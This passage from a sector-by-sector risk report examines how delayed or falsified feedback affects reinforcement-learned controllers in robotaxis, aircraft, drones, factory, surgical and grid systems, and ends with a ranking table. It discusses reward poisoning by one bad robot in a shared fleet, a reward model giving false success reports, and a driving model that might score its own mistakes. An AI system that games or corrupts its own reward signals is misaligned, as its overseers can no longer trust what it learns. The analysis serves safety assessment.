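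The failure also affected Baidu's competitors. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide (Fortune, 2026) and did not allow them again until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The June draft of China's new safety standard requires a car that loses contact to handle the situation with its own computer.

### Remote staff who answered too late

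On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog and delayed some answers.

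The driving software uses such an answer as an input, so this was an observation delay, caused by a backlog of human work instead of a slow sensor. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, about one for every four dark signals crossed. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

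Faster networks would not have helped much. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, with an average network delay of 150 milliseconds for those in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute, so the team can answer 70 a minute. If 90 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits over four minutes. The stopped cars can then worsen traffic for the rest of the fleet. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

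Waymo does not say in its account how it trained its driving policy, and the stoppages came from the confirmation procedure. The company has since begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can make more decisions without remote staff, but a false message could reach the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

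Network delay matters much more when remote staff steer the car themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two low-damage crashes in Austin that happened while remote operators were driving. One car hit a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1 metre in 250 milliseconds. Engadget does not mention delay as a cause of either crash, so the crashes are evidence only that people sometimes drive these cars over a network.

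### One driving model in many vehicles

The evidence of reinforcement learning is better for ordinary production cars. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, says its systems are in more than 1.1 million production cars, according to 凤凰网科技's *给无人驾驶造“火箭”，物理AI第一股毛利大涨75%* (2026). It now trains a single base model through pretraining, simulation and reinforcement learning, but the article doesn't give the number of cars that run a version trained this way. Momenta is extending this technology from private cars to delivery vans and robotaxis, so a flaw in the base model could reach all three kinds of vehicle, even if their sensors and safety monitors differ.

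Developers are also shortening the time between collecting data and training on it. DeepRoute.ai's press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) reports that software has cut the company's data-processing cycle from over five days to about 12 hours. More than 250,000 cars have the company's systems, and its target is one million by the end of the year. A single model drives, picks out important events and scores driving behaviour, largely without human involvement. The release does not say that these scores serve as rewards. If they did, the model could give high scores to its own mistakes and so reinforce them.

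The 12 hours cover only data processing. If new versions ever reached customers at that pace, 250,000 cars each driving an hour a day would log 125,000 hours on each version before the next one replaced it. That is one twenty-fourth of the three million failure-free hours needed to support a claim of at most one failure per million hours. A large fleet gathers experience quickly, but an error in a new version would also reach many cars quickly.

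The market for driverless delivery vans is even more concentrated. China had more than 33,000 of these vehicles at the end of 2025, according to NTV's *Momenta robovan sektörüne giriyor, Çin'in sürücüsüz teslimat pazarı kızışıyor* (2026). By early 2026, the largest maker, Zelos, had over 25,000 vans and about half the market, and three makers together had over 95%. China has no nationwide product approval for these vans, so each city sets its own rules. The makers have not disclosed how much the vans' driving policies rely on reinforcement learning.

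### Aircraft that lose their position

Aviation has by far the largest record of false observations, although people were flying the aircraft. GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day, according to *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). A forged signal can move an aircraft's position on the cockpit screen by miles. It can also set off the ground-proximity alarm, with its instruction to pull up, when the aircraft is at a safe height. Pilots sometimes switch the alarm off, which leaves them without a warning they may need later in the flight.

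According to Hunt's report, false signals can affect an aircraft's clocks as well as its position, and pilots sometimes have to disconnect the clocks from GPS. A learned controller that gets both its position and its time from one satellite receiver could lose the position measurement and the means of checking its age in the same attack.

Most aircraft cope because their crews have other ways to navigate. In November 2026, about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for about 20 minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The seven bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport all landed safely using backup systems.

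The pilots of a medical flight in New Mexico lost GPS on 14 May 2026 because the US military was jamming the area, as WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports. An air traffic controller gave them headings and persuaded the military to stop. When the pilots said they could see the airport, the controller allowed the jamming to resume. The aircraft then hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. Investigators have not determined the cause, and a retired airline pilot said that losing GPS should not by itself bring down an aircraft.

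Interference also contributed to the December 2024 crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight, which killed 38 people. According to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija*, the interference kept the crew from landing at their intended airport but was not the primary cause of the crash.

No controller trained by reinforcement learning flew any of these aircraft. The incidents show how common bad position data is and how much a crew can do about it. The New Mexico pilots could ask for headings and look out of the window, and the air traffic controller could telephone the military. A learned controller would have such alternatives only if its designers built them in.

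### Drones with fewer alternatives

Small drones often have no crew and fewer independent instruments than larger aircraft. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour, and the organisers blamed jamming of their satellite signals. The drones were following programmed routes, so no learned policy was involved. Because they all relied on the same signal, they could fail together without sharing a policy.

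The evidence about learned drone controllers comes mainly from simulation. Dash and colleagues' undefended quadcopter crashed every time it received forged satellite positions, but every run included an attack, so the crash rate cannot be compared with an airline's accident record.

Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that militaries are adding AI to drones so that they can navigate and choose targets without a radio link. This removes one channel that an enemy can jam, but the drone then depends more on its cameras and other onboard sensors, and no remote pilot can correct it. Gaur doesn't describe how these systems learn. Some may use reinforcement learning, and others may combine conventional flight control with an image-recognition neural network.

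### Robots that learn at work

Factory robots are the clearest case of learning on deployed machines. AgiBot's pilot production line and the 16-robot fleet are both examples, although the fleet was still an experiment. The sector also has evidence of false rewards on a physical machine. In the *Robometer* study, a reward model accidentally gave an arm many false reports of success during reinforcement learning.

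Pooling the robots' experience dilutes a fault in one robot but spreads its effects to all of them through the shared policy. If one robot in a fleet of 16 always returns false rewards, it corrupts about 6% of the data. In the earlier two-action example with rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker had to falsify more than 4.8% of each action's rewards to reverse a true gap of 0.05. One bad robot would therefore be enough to make all 16 prefer the worse action. In a fleet of 96, one robot supplies about 1% of the data, which is just enough to reverse a gap of 0.01. These calculations assume that the bad robot tries the two actions as often as the others do and that every reward it sends favours the worse one. A broken success sensor that always reports failure would do less harm.

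Late feedback also caused the robot arm that Li and colleagues attacked to hit a table, but that arm used conventional motion-planning software rather than reinforcement learning.

Some commercial robots would be easy to reach. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, which uses reinforcement learning to train its robots to walk. An attacker nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. An intruder with full control of a robot's computer could also delay observations or falsify rewards, though the researchers did not use the flaw to do either.

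Warehouses have the largest robot fleets. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a single AI model, DeepFleet, would coordinate the fleet's movements. Amazon trained DeepFleet on recorded robot traffic, so the fleet is more an example of large-scale shared control than of reinforcement learning. There seems to be no published case of late or false feedback causing an accident with a learned warehouse controller, but operators have little reason to report feedback failures that only cause congestion.

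Factories are safer than roads because a fenced robot arm can usually stop without hurting anyone. Humanoids are an exception, because they need working motors to stay upright and are meant to work near people. If they become common in factories, stopping will be a less dependable fallback.

### Surgeons and medical robots

No reinforcement-learned controller appears to be in routine surgical use. The most widely used surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, has more than 10,000 installations, but it copies the movements of a surgeon's hands and does not make its own decisions. Research systems are more independent. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins University robot performed a main stage of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs, after learning by imitation from recordings of surgeons.

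The best-known security experiments also used a robot under human control. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked the Raven II, a research robot that receives a surgeon's commands over a network, while volunteers used it to move small blocks. Delaying, dropping or changing the commands made the arms jerky and the task harder. The researchers could also make the robot unusable by repeatedly triggering its safety stop.

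In an operation, such a stop could itself harm the patient. Holding the instruments still is safe for a moment, but a patient who is bleeding needs the surgeon to continue or switch to another method. A short delay can also cause harm, because an instrument moving at 5 cm/s travels 1 centimetre in 200 milliseconds, far enough to cut the wrong tissue.

Surgery currently has little exposure to problems with reinforcement learning, although the possible harm is serious. There is also little evidence about how a surgical policy trained on rewards would behave when images arrive late.

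### Process plants and power grids

Process plants already use some reinforcement learning. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and it went into regular use there the following year. Many plant processes change slowly, so operators may have minutes to notice a bad command, and a plant can often be shut down safely if the steps are taken in the right order.

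Timing attacks can work on real industrial equipment. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning attacker to disrupt a liquid-mixing testbed by delaying its control messages. The testbed ran on an ordinary Siemens controller.

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) subjected learned controllers to false data and blocked signals. In one design, the policy adjusts the settings of a PID controller within fixed limits instead of commanding the machine directly. A PID controller is a standard program that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The most resilient controllers were trained with a reward for reducing a combined measure of present and accumulated error. The fixed limits would restrict the damage from a false reading, provided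 engineers check that the controller is stable at every setting within them.

Power grids have less room to stop. Generators have to keep the frequency of the current close to 50 or 60 cycles a second, and a central controller corrects slow deviations by adjusting their output. In the simplest model, the deviation e(t) follows

de/dt = −K·e(t−τ)

where τ is the delay and K is the share of the error that the controller removes per second. The deviation dies away only if K·τ is below π/2. With K at 0.1 per second, the controller tolerates a delay of up to 15.7 seconds. The lane-keeping car with K = 0.4 per step tolerated only three steps, or 0.3 seconds at ten decisions a second. A real grid also has turbines and valves that respond slowly, so its limit is lower than in this model.

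An attacker who delays measurements for long enough can make a power grid's frequency control unstable. Sargolzaei, Yen and Abdelghani showed this in 2014 on a simulated grid with two connected areas and a conventional controller. Later studies used reinforcement learning to train attackers to disturb frequency control, but these were also simulations, as Pasikhani and colleagues point out. These studies don't show that reinforcement learning controls the frequency of a real grid.

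### The sectors side by side

The answers below describe the situation at the end of 2026. "No known case" means that no case appears in public sources. In secretive fields such as military drones, this is weak evidence that none exists.

| Question | Road vehicles | Drones and aircraft | Factory and warehouse robots | Medical robots | Process plants and grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is reinforcement learning in use? | Yes, in production cars | Races and test flights; routine use unclear | Yes, in some robots | No known routine use | Yes, in a few plants |
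| Does learning continue on the machine? | No known case; makers send updates | No known case | Yes, in pilot projects | No known case | Unclear |
| Who can reach the feedback? | Remote staff, network intruders, people near the sensors | Anyone with a strong enough transmitter | Staff, network intruders, sometimes people nearby | Hospital staff, network intruders | Plant staff, network intruders |
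| How quickly can an error cause harm? | Within a second | Seconds to minutes | Within a second if people are close | Within a second | Seconds to hours |
| Is there a safe state? | The roadside, but not a traffic lane | Landing, which takes time | Usually a stop | Holding still, but only briefly | Often a shutdown for plants, but not for a grid |
| How many machines share a policy? | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Unclear | Dozens in published fleets | Few, in research | Usually one plant |
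| Did the incidents or experiments involve a reinforcement-learned controller? | Not stated for either mass stoppage | Only in simulation | Yes for the false rewards, no for the delayed arm | No | No in the timing attacks, yes in Garcés and colleagues' tests |

### A ranking for now and for later

The ranking depends on whether learning spreads to deployed machines and how much weight severity gets. Each column ranks the sectors by judgement based on the table, with 1 as the most exposed.

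| Sector | Now | If learning on machines spreads | Now, severity first | If learning spreads, severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Factory and warehouse robots | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Drones and aircraft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Process plants and grids | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Medical robots | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Road vehicles are the most exposed today because they combine reinforcement learning, high speed and very large fleets. They are mainly exposed to late or false observations and to errors that entered the shared model during training. Factory robots come second because a few already learn while working, but those fleets are small. Aircraft come third because there is very little sign that learned policies control them in routine service. They suffer far more interference than road vehicles or factory robots, however, and would rank first for exposure to bad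 data in general.

If learning on deployed machines spreads, factory and warehouse robots would probably become the most exposed. These robots have a practical reason to learn on the job because simulators model contact and friction poorly, and the rewards they receive often come from hurried people or fallible models. Carmakers can collect data from the road and train elsewhere, which leaves time to test an update before release. They would have less time for this if they released new versions every few hours. Medical robots would be slower to adopt learning on deployed machines because a hospital can't let a policy explore on patients.

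Several missing facts could change this ranking. Baidu has not published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, so it is unclear whether late data contributed. A count of drones that fly with reinforcement-learned policies could move drones up to second place or down to last. For cars, it would help to know which production versions learned from rewards and whether the makers' scoring models have errors like those of the robot reward models. Warehouse and surgical robots may look safer than they are because nobody has published the relevant tests. Public reports of road and robot accidents rarely give the age of the data the controller was using, so some accidents caused by delay may have been attributed to other causes.

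Average losses can hide severity. Suppose false labels make a factory scrap €1,000 of parts every week, or €52,000 a year, while a robotaxi fleet has one failure in 20 years that costs €1 million and kills someone. The fleet's average financial loss is €50,000 a year, slightly less than the factory's, but most people would want to prevent the fleet failure first. Giving severity more weight moves factory robots down in the ranking, since most can stop safely, and moves aircraft and grids up, since they can't. Medical robots stay last for now because they hardly use reinforcement learning. They would overtake factory robots if they began to learn in service, since a surgical error can kill a patient before anyone can intervene.
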